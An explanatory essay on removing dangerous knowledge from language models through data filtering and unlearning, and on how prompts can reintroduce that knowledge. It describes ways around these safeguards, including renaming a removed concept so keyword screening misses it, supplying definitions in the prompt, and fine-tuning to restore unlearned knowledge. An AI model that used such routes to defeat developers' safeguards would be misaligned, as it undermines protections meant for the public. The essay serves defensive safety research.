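# Prompts that put removed knowledge back into a language model, and how to screen for them

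## How knowledge is removed from a language model, and what a prompt can still supply

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from them. They can leave it out of the training data (data filtering) or change the finished model so that it no longer holds or shows the knowledge (unlearning). Neither method controls what a user types, and a capable model can reason from a prompt about things its training data never contained. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) introduced the word "ununlearning" for supplying removed knowledge in the prompt, which can more plainly be called reintroduction. A company that runs a model for the public can try to catch such requests by screening them, which means deciding whether to answer, limit, review or refuse them before or while the model answers.

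### Weights and prompts

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of text. During training, the developer feeds in enormous amounts of writing and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Whatever the model retains of chemistry or French grammar is spread across the weights, so nobody can find a fact there and delete it like a row in a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its argument on this point.

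The other place a model finds information is the prompt, which includes the user's message, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents that a search tool has fetched. In-context learning is the ability to use facts, definitions or examples from the prompt without any change to the weights. Suppose a prompt defines a "florp" as any whole number divisible by both 3 and 7, and asks whether 84 is a florp. Even if the word appears nowhere in the training data, a competent model answers yes, because its weights already encode how to divide and it can read the definition in the prompt.

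*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, measured this by putting worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and found that larger models gained more from them than smaller ones. A recent textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), describes in-context learning as a way to activate what the model learned in training. That is only partly true of the florp, because the model learned division in training but got the definition from the prompt. The definition is the part that matters once a developer has tried to remove knowledge from a model.

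### Why developers want some knowledge out

In 2025 several companies said publicly that their models might soon help people build weapons, or that they could no longer rule this out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects these statements. Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) worry that coding assistants let novices carry out cyberattacks that used to need skill.

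The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. But the knowledge stays in the model, and users keep finding phrasings ("jailbreaks") that get around the refusal. Li and colleagues therefore argue for removing the knowledge, since a model that lacks it can't reveal it even when jailbroken. This is a good argument about knowledge stored in the weights, but it doesn't cover knowledge supplied in a prompt.

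Most of the knowledge in question is dual-use, meaning that it can serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. Security staff who break into their own company's systems to find weaknesses use much the same knowledge as criminal hackers, and Li and colleagues concede that unlearning it may hurt defenders as much as attackers. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive formulas for some toxic molecules, but removing high-school chemistry to prevent that would be far too broad. Developers therefore remove a narrow piece of knowledge and leave the surrounding science in place. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model may then rebuild the missing piece by recombining the harmless knowledge around it. The model doesn't need to do this if a user supplies the piece in a prompt.

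### Leaving it out: data filtering

O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed public account of filtering training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered versions of it. They aimed to remove knowledge that serves as a harmless proxy for biological-weapons expertise.

The researchers' full pipeline has two stages. The first is a quick search for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. More than 90% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged, so they stay in the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, which separates texts on the unwanted subject from other biology that uses the same vocabulary. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did. For most of the training data, the researchers skipped the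 classifier and removed everything the blocklist had flagged, 8.42% of the documents, because they preferred losing harmless biology to letting unwanted text through.

Filtering worked by the researchers' measures. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects, and in one test format they answered questions on the removed subject no better than chance.

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't remove knowledge from a finished model. It also works by removing documents, and ideas often survive in other documents that nobody thought to remove. Bogen and colleagues give a harmless example involving CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Its training set contains no unlicensed copies of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own snapshots from places like Disney World, and the model still draws something very like Mickey Mouse.

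### Taking it out: unlearning

Unlearning began as a privacy tool, for people who wanted their data out of a model that had already trained on it. This origin explains its strictest definition. Write $A$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the training data and $F$ for the part to forget. An unlearning procedure $U$ is exact if

$$U(A(D), F) \;\text{ has the same distribution as }\; A(D \setminus F),$$

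so that its result is equivalent to a model that never trained on $F$. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on identical data produce different weights. Retraining from scratch without $F$ satisfies it trivially, at a cost that is usually prohibitive for a large model. Cheaper exact schemes exist, but they typically require the developer to have organised the original training with later deletions in mind.

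Approximate (or inexact) unlearning alters the existing weights and aims for a result close to $A(D \setminus F)$. Strictly, the term covers only methods with a proof of closeness. Most methods called unlearning in language models have no such proof. They make certain outputs less likely, which Bogen and colleagues prefer to call output suppression. Residual knowledge is knowledge that such a method hides but leaves in the weights.

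Data filtering also produces the right-hand side of the definition if the filter catches exactly $F$. Therefore, as Shumailov and colleagues point out, no unlearning method can remove knowledge better than never training on it. Any weakness of a perfectly filtered model is also a weakness of exact unlearning. A further problem with weapons knowledge is that nobody can write $F$ down as a list of files.

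Representation misdirection (RMU) is the approximate method that researchers most often compare against. As text passes through a model, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation. RMU trains the model further so that text on the unwanted subject produces a representation close to a random direction, while ordinary text keeps its original representation. Li and colleagues describe a variant, CUT, that steers along the difference between the model's representations of a novice and an expert in the subject.

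*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breaking. This method also trains on a harmful set and a harmless set, but it chooses no target direction. The training penalises any positive cosine similarity between the altered model's representation of a harmful text and the original model's, $\max(0, \cos(r_{\text{new}}, r_{\text{old}}))$, until the two are at right angles. If the altered model then starts a harmful answer, its output breaks down partway through. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method cut the average rate of compliance with harmful requests across a range of attacks from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no change on general benchmarks.

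That experiment tested refusal under attack, not forgetting. But the technique interferes with how the model processes a subject, wherever the text about it came from. This appealed to O'Brien and colleagues because their filtered models could still use removed knowledge when a prompt contained it.

### WMDP and what its scores leave out

A test of whether removal has worked can't consist of real weapons knowledge, because publishing the test would spread that knowledge. Li and colleagues instead created WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.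 *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives the size of the public set as 3,668 questions, while one version of the original paper gives 4,157.

With CUT, Li and colleagues lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cyber ones. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam across school and university subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, related subjects whose decline barely shows in the average.

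They take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score proves less, because a model may know the parts but be unable to put them together in order. The test is also a flawed measure of recall, because some answers can be guessed. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They discarded every question that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868.

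The larger gap is that WMDP tests only recall. It doesn't require a model to plan, troubleshoot or work through material the user supplies. Bogen and colleagues complain that evaluations of this sort often fail to test whether a prompt can supply the missing information, so a model can score at chance on WMDP and still be quite useful to someone who provides a textbook. Researchers still use WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) evaluates a new unlearning method on it, with RMU as the baseline, on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

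### How well removal holds

The first results for unlearning looked strong. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the answers from their unlearned models' internal representations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. The attack succeeded on the original Yi-34B, a larger model, in under 50 steps, but got gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. However, they tried it on only one question from each of two subjects.

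Later researchers tested unlearned models by training them a little further (fine-tuning). If brief fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, it was probably never gone. Most methods do badly on this test. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing post-training safeguards fail within several hundred steps. In their own experiments, circuit breaking wore off quickly even when the extra training text was unrelated to biology. Their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the removed subject.

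The newest work intervenes earlier in training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text, as a harmless stand-in, out of the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. At every fiftieth training step, they also added a suppression step that made the model worse at predicting a portion of the removed text. They then measured how much medical text a model needed in later fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU, and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression steps, about twenty times the first figure.

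These numbers seem inconsistent with O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 300 million tokens, but the two teams measured different things. One measured how well a model predicts medical prose, and the other how well it answers specialist questions. A model can probably learn the style of medical writing long before it learns the facts. The models also differ in size. Still, 2.09 million tokens is roughly a ten-thousandth of the model's training data, so it is fair to say that the removal is harder to undo, but not that the knowledge is gone.

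Most people who talk to a chatbot can't fine-tune it, so prompt-only tests better reflect what they can do. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 sample questions with answers before each test question. Given these prompts, filtered models revealed less than unfiltered ones but more than circuit-broken ones, and models with both protections resisted the prompts. All of this evidence comes from small research models. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but as of 2025 none had given precise details of what they filtered or how they checked the result.

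### The user who can only send prompts

Reintroduction needs very little access. We assume a user who can only send prompts to a hosted model and read the replies. The weights are on the provider's computers, so the user can't inspect or retrain them, or switch off a filter in front of them. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, but that is a stronger kind of access and a different problem. Li and colleagues assume nearly the same attacker for WMDP, though theirs can also see the probabilities behind each word of the reply.

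The user can still bring material from elsewhere, such as a published paper or notes they only half understand. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who already has a recipe from another source and asks the model to explain the parts they cannot follow. Removing knowledge from the model can only make it worse at explaining the recipe, because the recipe itself came from the user. A developer who wants the model to keep teaching chemistry will not make it much worse at explaining.

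Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy of an open-weight model. Bogen and colleagues note that such models cannot implement system-level guardrails on their own. A copy has outside screening only if the person running it adds some, and that person can also remove it. Users can fine-tune the model as they please, and the developer cannot recall copies already in circulation. Research on tamper resistance therefore concentrates on open-weight models, because any protection they have must survive inside the weights.

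The provider of a hosted model is better placed because it handles every request. It can read the text, the conversation around it, and the account details, which sometimes include a verified name or profession. If a vaccine researcher and someone who intends harm both paste in the same journal passage and ask for the same help, which of these observations, if any, would let the provider tell them apart?

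## Reintroducing removed knowledge through a prompt

If the developer had removed knowledge of that journal passage's subject from the model, both users have put it back, at least for the length of the conversation. Shumailov and colleagues' definition of reintroduction includes knowledge the model never learned, so it covers data filtering as well as unlearning. They argue from one line of notation and two small examples, and they report no experiments. The example about tigers is the clearer one.

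### The definition and the tiger

Let $M$ be the original model and $X$ everything it can take as input, in training or in use. The developer marks part of this, $\hat X$, as impermissible. An unlearning method $u$ takes the model and the marked part and returns an unlearned model, $\hat M = u(M, \hat X)$. Shumailov and colleagues claim that a user can then find a prompt for which

$$M(\hat X) \approx \hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X).$$

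On the left, the original model responds to the removed material. On the right, the unlearned model gets the same material with extra text and responds in roughly the same way.

The notation is informal. $\hat X$ has to stand for both the material that the developer removes and what a user later asks about it, and the formula doesn't specify how close the two outputs must be. It is probably best to read the formula as a condition on each question about the removed subject, which is met if some prompt makes the unlearned model answer as the original would have.

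In the tiger example, Shumailov and colleagues start with six features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. They treat these as axioms, the smallest pieces of knowledge in the model, and build three concepts from them.

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

The developer wants the model never to reason about tigers, and removes that concept perfectly. The concepts "ear", "eye" and "tail" stay because the model needs them for cats, and "big" and "striped" stay because it needs them for zebras. Removing "striped" would make the model worse at reasoning about zebras, which are an acceptable topic.

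A user tells the model that a "morrick" is a big, striped cat and asks whether a morrick has a tail. The model still has the concept of a cat, so it can answer yes, and it can also explain how a morrick differs from a zebra. The unlearned model answers questions like these about morricks as the original model answered them about tigers. The change of name comes from the paper's other example, in which the developer removes every use of one hazardous word and the user describes the thing under a different name. The prompt would also work with the word "tiger", but a search for "tiger" would miss the version that uses "morrick".

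The prompt doesn't restore everything about tigers. The six features don't imply where tigers live or what they eat, so the user would have to supply those facts separately. The formula therefore holds only for questions the model can answer by combining the prompt with its retained knowledge.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on why the developer removed the knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to content regulation, where a developer wants a model to be unable to do something. If a developer promised that the model would not reason about tigers, and a prompt lets it do so, the developer has not kept that promise. But someone who asks a company to remove her records from a model still gets what she asked for, even if a stranger later types those records into a prompt.

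### Other ways removed knowledge comes back

Reintroduction is easy to confuse with three other things a user might do. The four differ in where the missing information comes from and in whether they would work on a model that had never trained on that information.

| What the user does | Source of the missing information | Works on a model that never trained on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the knowledge in a prompt (reintroduction) | The prompt | Yes |
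| Rephrases a question until the model answers (residual knowledge) | The weights | No |
| Trains the model further on related text | The weights, if the text lacks the answers | No |
| Collects harmless answers and combines them | Separate facts the model still holds | Yes |

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that further training on related text often restores removed knowledge rather than teaching it again. They trained unlearned models on general encyclopedia text about the Harry Potter books, and one then reproduced passages of the novels word for word. Public medical articles had a similar effect on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) explicitly requires that the extra training text not contain the information needed to answer the test questions, so any answers that return must have been in the weights.

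*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares an unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the removed data. Ideally, further training on harmless text does not recover the target in the retrained model, but it tends to do so in the unlearned model. The same comparison would work for prompts. If a prompt produces the removed knowledge in both models, either the prompt supplied the missing knowledge or the models could derive it. If it works only on the unlearned model, that model still contained the knowledge. Few developers will retrain a large model for this test, but a model trained on filtered data can serve as a rough substitute.

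*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that further training effectively produces a new model, so it is an indirect way to learn what the old one contained. Its own experiments change only the prompt and still recover supposedly unlearned knowledge. A prompt can therefore draw out knowledge that remained in the model as well as reintroduce knowledge that was removed, and the use of a prompt doesn't show which happened.

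A user can recover a removed fact by combining harmless answers, without any prior knowledge of it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give an example with an invented family in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. A developer removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but when asked, the model still outputs that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. A user can infer the removed fact from those two answers, even though the model never states it.

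### The author of Harry Potter

*Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, AAAI 2025) shows how easy it is to confuse the categories. It cites Shumailov and colleagues for the observation that unlearned knowledge resurfaces through context, and gives the example of a model trained to forget J.K. Rowling. The model fails when asked who wrote Harry Potter, but names Rowling when asked who created the magical world that includes Diagon Alley and the Forbidden Forest.

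This looks like residual knowledge. The question contains two place names and no author, and a model that had never trained on the connection between "Diagon Alley" and "Rowling" could only guess the name. The unlearning seems to have suppressed the answer to one phrasing of the question but not to another.

The prompt would have reintroduced the removed knowledge if the user had written that J.K. Rowling invented Diagon Alley and then asked who wrote Harry Potter. The model would have taken Rowling's name from the prompt and the link between Diagon Alley and Harry Potter from its weights.

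Shumailov and colleagues are partly responsible for the confusion. Their introduction says that successfully unlearned knowledge can "resurface", which suggests that the model held it all along, but in their definition the user instructs the model in it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) similarly mixes the two ideas when it summarises this work as adversaries giving "contextual cues or descriptions" of a forgotten concept. A cue helps only if the model still holds the answer, but a description can help even if it doesn't.

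The difference matters because better unlearning could fix the Rowling case but not the tiger case, where the model had already lost the concept completely. Real prompts may well supply part of the missing knowledge and draw the rest out of the weights. With an approximately unlearned model, it will often be impossible to say how much came from the prompt and how much from the weights.

### Why exact unlearning is not enough

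The tiger example assumes exact unlearning, so reintroduction can happen even when unlearning is done perfectly. But the example supports the conclusion that removal fails to prevent harmful use only if four conditions hold: the developer has to leave useful building blocks in the model, the model can reason from a supplied definition, the user can supply that definition, and the answer gives the user something new.

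It is less obvious than the tiger example suggests that the building blocks have to stay. Perhaps the developer could remove some of them and do little damage. Wu and colleagues give a precise way to think about this. Let $K$ be the facts that a model holds and $R$ a set of rules, such as "if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child". The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ is the smallest set that contains $K$ and everything the rules can derive from it. Removing a set of facts $U$ deeply unlearns a target fact $k$ if

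$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R),$$

that is, if nobody can deduce the target from what remains. In the family example, the developer has to remove the fact about Camila's child and at least one of the two facts that imply it.

Wu and colleagues tested this with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, connected by 48 rules. They applied four unlearning methods to four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The methods easily removed the target fact itself. But when used to remove a single target deeply, they either removed too few of the supporting facts or also removed more than 20% of the unrelated ones.

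A newer method, which Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) present in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, is more selective. They start with a target fact, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, and search the model for chains of other facts that imply it. The search includes names that don't appear in the model's answers but that the researchers can decode from its internal representations. They discard chains that don't support the target and weight each remaining fact by the model's confidence in it. They then find the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain, and unlearn it along with the target. On models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, they report much deeper forgetting than from removing the target alone, and the models stayed useful. The method can only break the chains that the search finds, but the results suggest that a developer can remove some of the supporting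 facts without ruining the model.

Deep unlearning helps against a model that deduces a removed fact by itself, but much less against a user who supplies facts. With a prompt $P$, the model can work from $(K \setminus U) \cup P$, and deep unlearning has no guarantee for that larger set. Removing no more than necessary makes the user's job easier. Wu and colleagues call a removal set minimal if removing any smaller part of it would leave the target deducible. Putting back any single fact from a minimal set therefore makes the target deducible again, at least for a model that applies the rules reliably to what it reads. If the developer removed the facts naming Camila's child and Camila's husband, a user who types in the husband's name can recover the child's name. A developer can force the user to supply more facts by removing more, but then the model loses more unrelated knowledge.

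Family trees also make the developer's task look easier than it usually is, because all the rules are written down. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a specific fact, from a capability, which emerges when many pieces of knowledge interact, perhaps across several fields. A model that has unlearned how to exploit security flaws may rebuild the ability from basic programming concepts. No one can list every combination of harmless knowledge that would add up to a harmful capability, so developers can't compute which facts to remove. Barez and colleagues present this as an open problem, and because of it, any model worth using will very likely retain some knowledge that could help rebuild a harmful capability.

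### Whether the model can use it, and whether the user has it

The model must also be able to reason from what the user supplies. Not everything is as easy to define as a big, striped cat, and Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions alone don't let models solve every task perfectly.

Some forms of unlearning may also stop a model from using what it reads. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), researchers removed material from Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, by gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly. Its score on the removed material fell from 78.90 to 0.00. When they put five examples from that material in the prompt before each question, the score rose to only 0.01. This shows that mentioning a removed subject in a prompt doesn't always bring it back, though the result covers only one model, and five examples from a subject are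 not the same as a definition of what someone is asking about.

Better evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who found that circuit breaking, unlike data filtering, impaired a model's ability to answer from a passage that contained the answer. This weakens one step in the argument of Shumailov and colleagues, who reason that if reintroduction works on a perfectly unlearned model, imperfect unlearning can only make the problem worse. Imperfect unlearning does leave more knowledge in the weights, but it can also make the model less able to use knowledge supplied in a prompt.

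Removal methods remain vulnerable to prompts that supply the removed knowledge if the model can still understand it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduces a way to confine chosen knowledge to one part of a model and then remove it, and tests it on Spanish and on biology from Wikipedia. The researchers expect their models to be as susceptible to information supplied in a prompt as models trained on filtered data, and they present removal as one of several layers of protection.

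Developers may not want to close this gap entirely. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* examines how unlearning affects a model's ability to use forgotten knowledge that someone explicitly provides, a question it describes as largely overlooked. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could filter dual-use knowledge out of the training data, keep it in a separate database and connect the database only for trusted users. This works only if the model can reason from supplied knowledge, and an untrusted user with their own copy would rely on the same ability.

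The removed knowledge can be trivial or impossible for a user to obtain. If it is in a published paper, the model's search tool may even retrieve it. When the knowledge is secret or nobody has written it down, removal works well against anyone who doesn't already have it.

In an intermediate case, the knowledge is public but the user doesn't know what to look for. A beginner who has never heard of a technique can't easily ask a model to explain a paper about it. But one fact can be enough, as in the family example, and Shumailov and colleagues observe that a small harmless addition might lead a model to a harmful conclusion. They ask who would then be responsible, since the user, the developer and the original source each contributed part of the answer.

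### What the user gains

Someone who can type the missing knowledge into a prompt already has it, so the model may add little. O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that if a model can find hazardous information with a search tool, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably offers limited uplift. Bogen and colleagues raise a similar doubt about ordinary search engines but treat it as outside their scope.

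The objection is serious and applies to some of the evidence for reintroduction. O'Brien and colleagues asked for test questions that non-experts would find hard without the abstract of a biology paper but trivial with it. A filtered model that answers such a question has used the removed knowledge, so the test does what they needed, but a person with the abstract could have answered too.

Still, someone can have a text without being able to use it. For example, a harpsichord owner who wants to tune the instrument might have a table of intervals from one book, a chapter on listening for beats from another, and a forum post that gets one of the intervals wrong. A model with all this in its prompt could explain what a beat is, put the steps in order and point out that the post contradicts the table. That reply might enable the owner to do a tuning they couldn't have done from the texts alone,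 but it would add very little for a professional tuner.

Uplift therefore depends on the person as well as the model. Bogen and colleagues quote OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, which sets separate conditions for experts and for people with basic training in a field. The model must enable a new kind of threat for an expert, but for someone with basic training it only has to give meaningfully better help towards a known kind. Bogen and colleagues also describe a user who lacks only one detail, such as the behaviour of a single chemical reaction. That detail is harmless by itself and becomes dangerous only when combined with what the user already knows.

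In another of their examples, the model's output is quite different from the user's input. A company retrains a model from scratch without the records of one person, $p_0$, but the training data still contains records of similar people, $p_1, \ldots, p_n$. A user then enters some details about $p_0$, perhaps public ones such as her address and age, and the model infers her health status from patterns it learned from the others.

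The removal in this example is exact. The prompt didn't contain her health status either, so the user didn't reintroduce it the way the other user reintroduced the tiger. The user supplied facts from which the model could infer it, as in the family example, but here the rule is a statistical pattern and may give the wrong answer. Bogen and colleagues note that even a wrong inference may violate her privacy. The example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often such inferences would be right. But it is a counterexample to the claim that people who supply information gain nothing new, because a user can supply an address, which is easy to find, and may learn a diagnosis, which usually isn't.

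The objection still holds when the user has and understands a complete, correct account, or only asks the model to look something up in the supplied text. It is also a reason to doubt that reintroduction makes removal pointless, because a user who has to find the right paper and recognise it as the right one has already done work that an unfiltered model might have done for them.

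## What experiments show about models given the missing information

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model can use removed knowledge that arrives in its prompt. Their models with 6.9 billion parameters suited this test because they were all trained on 550 billion tokens and differed mainly in filtering. The filtered models lacked knowledge that a prompt could restore. With only the question in the prompt, filtering lowered accuracy on the hardened WMDP biology questions from 43% to about 35%. In a format where the model can't compare the options, accuracy fell from 36% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

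### Closed book and open book

The test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The papers came from the collection the researchers used to build their filter, so the filtered models had probably never trained on them. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions. Each was meant to have one correct answer that experts would already know and other people would need the abstract to find. A harmless equivalent would be a question about which wood an obscure harpsichord maker used for his soundboards, based on an article about him.

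In the closed-book condition, the prompt contains the question and the four options. In the open-book condition, it also contains the abstract. If a model does badly closed-book and well open-book, the improvement must come from the abstract. The unfiltered model shows how well a model of this size uses the abstract when its training included the subject.

Filtered and unfiltered models both performed well when the prompt included the abstract, as the tiger example would suggest. The filter had removed specialist documents, but the models could still read English and still knew general biology, and they needed little else to find an answer in the abstract.

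The researchers then applied circuit breaking to the filtered models, and these models failed the same questions even when the prompt contained the answer. A variant that added latent adversarial training had the same effect. This technique disturbs a model's internal activations during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model against it. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also disrupts how a model processes text that the user pastes in.

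None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text, probably because fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking and leaves an ordinary filtered model, which can use the text. The failure therefore mostly concerns open-weight models and providers that sell fine-tuning.

### Reading and planning

O'Brien and colleagues describe the questions as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. That is hard to reconcile with their instructions to Claude, in which they asked for a challenging, PhD-level question that requires deep understanding and solid background knowledge even with the paper open. Small models did well, which suggests that many of the questions were easy, and a model can answer some questions of this kind by matching words in the abstract to words in one of the options.

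The test therefore measures reading and doesn't require a model to order steps or spot a mistake in a source, the kind of help the harpsichord owner needed. It is still unknown whether filtered models can give that help from supplied material.

The models were also weak, even for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. The unfiltered model scored 53%, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly larger open-weight model from Meta. None of the models had been trained further into chatbots. More capable models generally make better use of what is in a prompt, so I expect the result for filtering to hold for them too. The user of a large model may also get much more than a looked-up fact.

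It is harder to guess whether the result for circuit breaking would hold, because the abstracts were typical examples of the removed subject in their original scientific wording. We can't infer from success on those how well circuit breaking would work on a passage at the edge of the subject, or on one like the "morrick" prompt, which describes the same thing in different words.

### What legitimate readers could lose

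The abstracts come from published papers, which most people read for ordinary reasons. If a model breaks down whenever it is given this material, the vaccine researcher can't use it to summarise a paper in her own field or to check her reading of a method. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking had little effect on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't test whether a model can read a research paper on a related, harmless topic. The open-book test doesn't either, because all its questions concern the removed subject.

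There is some evidence that benchmarks miss this kind of damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for "knowledge holes", which are harmless questions that a model answers well before unlearning and badly afterwards. They tested four unlearning methods on 7-billion-parameter models. The most relevant here is RMU, applied to the WMDP biology material.

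The team took keywords from 200 of the papers to be forgotten and had a language model write 1,000 questions around them. They threw out questions that were badly formed or that the forgotten papers could help answer, which left 105. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade fell from 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 after it, and 48 of the 105 answers got the lowest grade, which usually meant they were incomplete or gibberish. For example, the unlearned model could no longer coherently answer how virology relates to fields such as molecular biology and medicine. Its score on MMLU, the broad exam, fell by about one percentage point.

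Ko and colleagues also report that 98.7% of answers to a second set of questions got the lowest grade. They found these questions with a search program that they rewarded for making the unlearned model fail, and kept 75. The result shows that many such questions exist, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would come across one. The figure of 48 out of 105 is a better guide to that, at least for people who ask about neighbouring subjects.

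Even that may understate the loss. The filtering removed 895 of the original 1,000 questions, and Ko and colleagues think this is because the papers to be forgotten contain much harmless text. Their definition of a knowledge hole excludes any question that those papers help to answer, because the developer meant to remove the answer, but a student who asks a harmless question of this kind still loses the answer.

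Repairing the damage from unlearning proved difficult. After unlearning a set of harmful answers with a different method, the team trained the model on the harmless questions it had lost the ability to answer. Its answers to those questions recovered, but 10% or 90% of its responses to the harmful prompts, depending on the training objective, became harmful again, up from none. The team also tried adding the lost questions to the material the model should keep and repeating the unlearning. The harmful answers did not return over three rounds, but each new search found more harmless questions that the model could no longer answer.

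Ko and colleagues did not test circuit breaking or give models passages to read. RMU and circuit breaking both change how a model represents a subject internally, so circuit breaking plausibly leaves similar holes, which could affect reading as well as recall. Someone could check this by giving circuit-broken models an open-book test on harmless biology papers.

### Filtering words instead of documents

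Removing knowledge more precisely might do less damage to neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter single tokens instead of whole documents. One of their example texts describes a water-saving way of growing crops and briefly mentions foodborne illnesses such as salmonella. A document filter has to discard the whole text or keep the medical passage, but a token filter can remove only the medical words.

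The models in these experiments had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology was the neighbouring subject the models were meant to retain. A small classifier marked each medical token. In one version (loss masking), the marked tokens stayed in the model's context, but it wasn't trained to predict them. In the other (removal), a placeholder replaced each marked token, so the model never received the original.

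At the largest size, a model trained with removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, and no worse in other subjects. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is mildly reassuring about results from small models. Filtering also held up better than RMU under later fine-tuning. A model treated with RMU needed only about one-thirteenth as much medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model as one trained with removal.

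These experiments measure what the models know without help. Rathi and Radford didn't repeat the open-book test, but they cite O'Brien and colleagues' result as a reason not to rely on filtering alone. They also suggest that sufficiently capable models might learn a removed skill from a few examples in a prompt, perhaps fetched by a search tool.

When asked common health questions, the filtered models repeated the medical terms but almost always misused them. One answer began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria." So a user who only names a removed subject may get very little from the model, and would have to explain the subject as well.

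Models trained with the two versions of token filtering might also differ in how well they can read a medical passage. Rathi and Radford point out that loss masking may let a model form some internal representation of medical words, because it sees them in context. Removal doesn't allow this. A model trained with removal might therefore be worse at using a supplied passage, which would make the knowledge somewhat harder to reintroduce and the model somewhat less useful to a doctor. This is a guess based on the design, and an open-book test of the two versions could settle it.

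### Whether a model notices what it is given

A model could also still be able to read a passage but decline to work with it. To do this, it must recognise the material as harmful while doing an ordinary task. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models for this, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. None of the models had undergone unlearning for the study, and the harmful texts covered hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but not weapons science.

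The researchers used an uncensored language model to write the texts, and kept 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as harmful. They paired each text with each of nine harmless tasks, which differed in how much they relied on the user's text. This gave 12,213 responses per model, and the researchers used the same classifier to decide which were harmful.

| Main source of the material | Task | Harmful responses, average of nine models |
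|---|---|---|
| The user's text | Translation | 51.2% |
| | Summarising | 40.0% |
| | Polishing | 31.9% |
| The user's text and the model's own knowledge | Explanation | 35.2% |
| | Story writing | 32.5% |
| | Extending the text | 26.8% |
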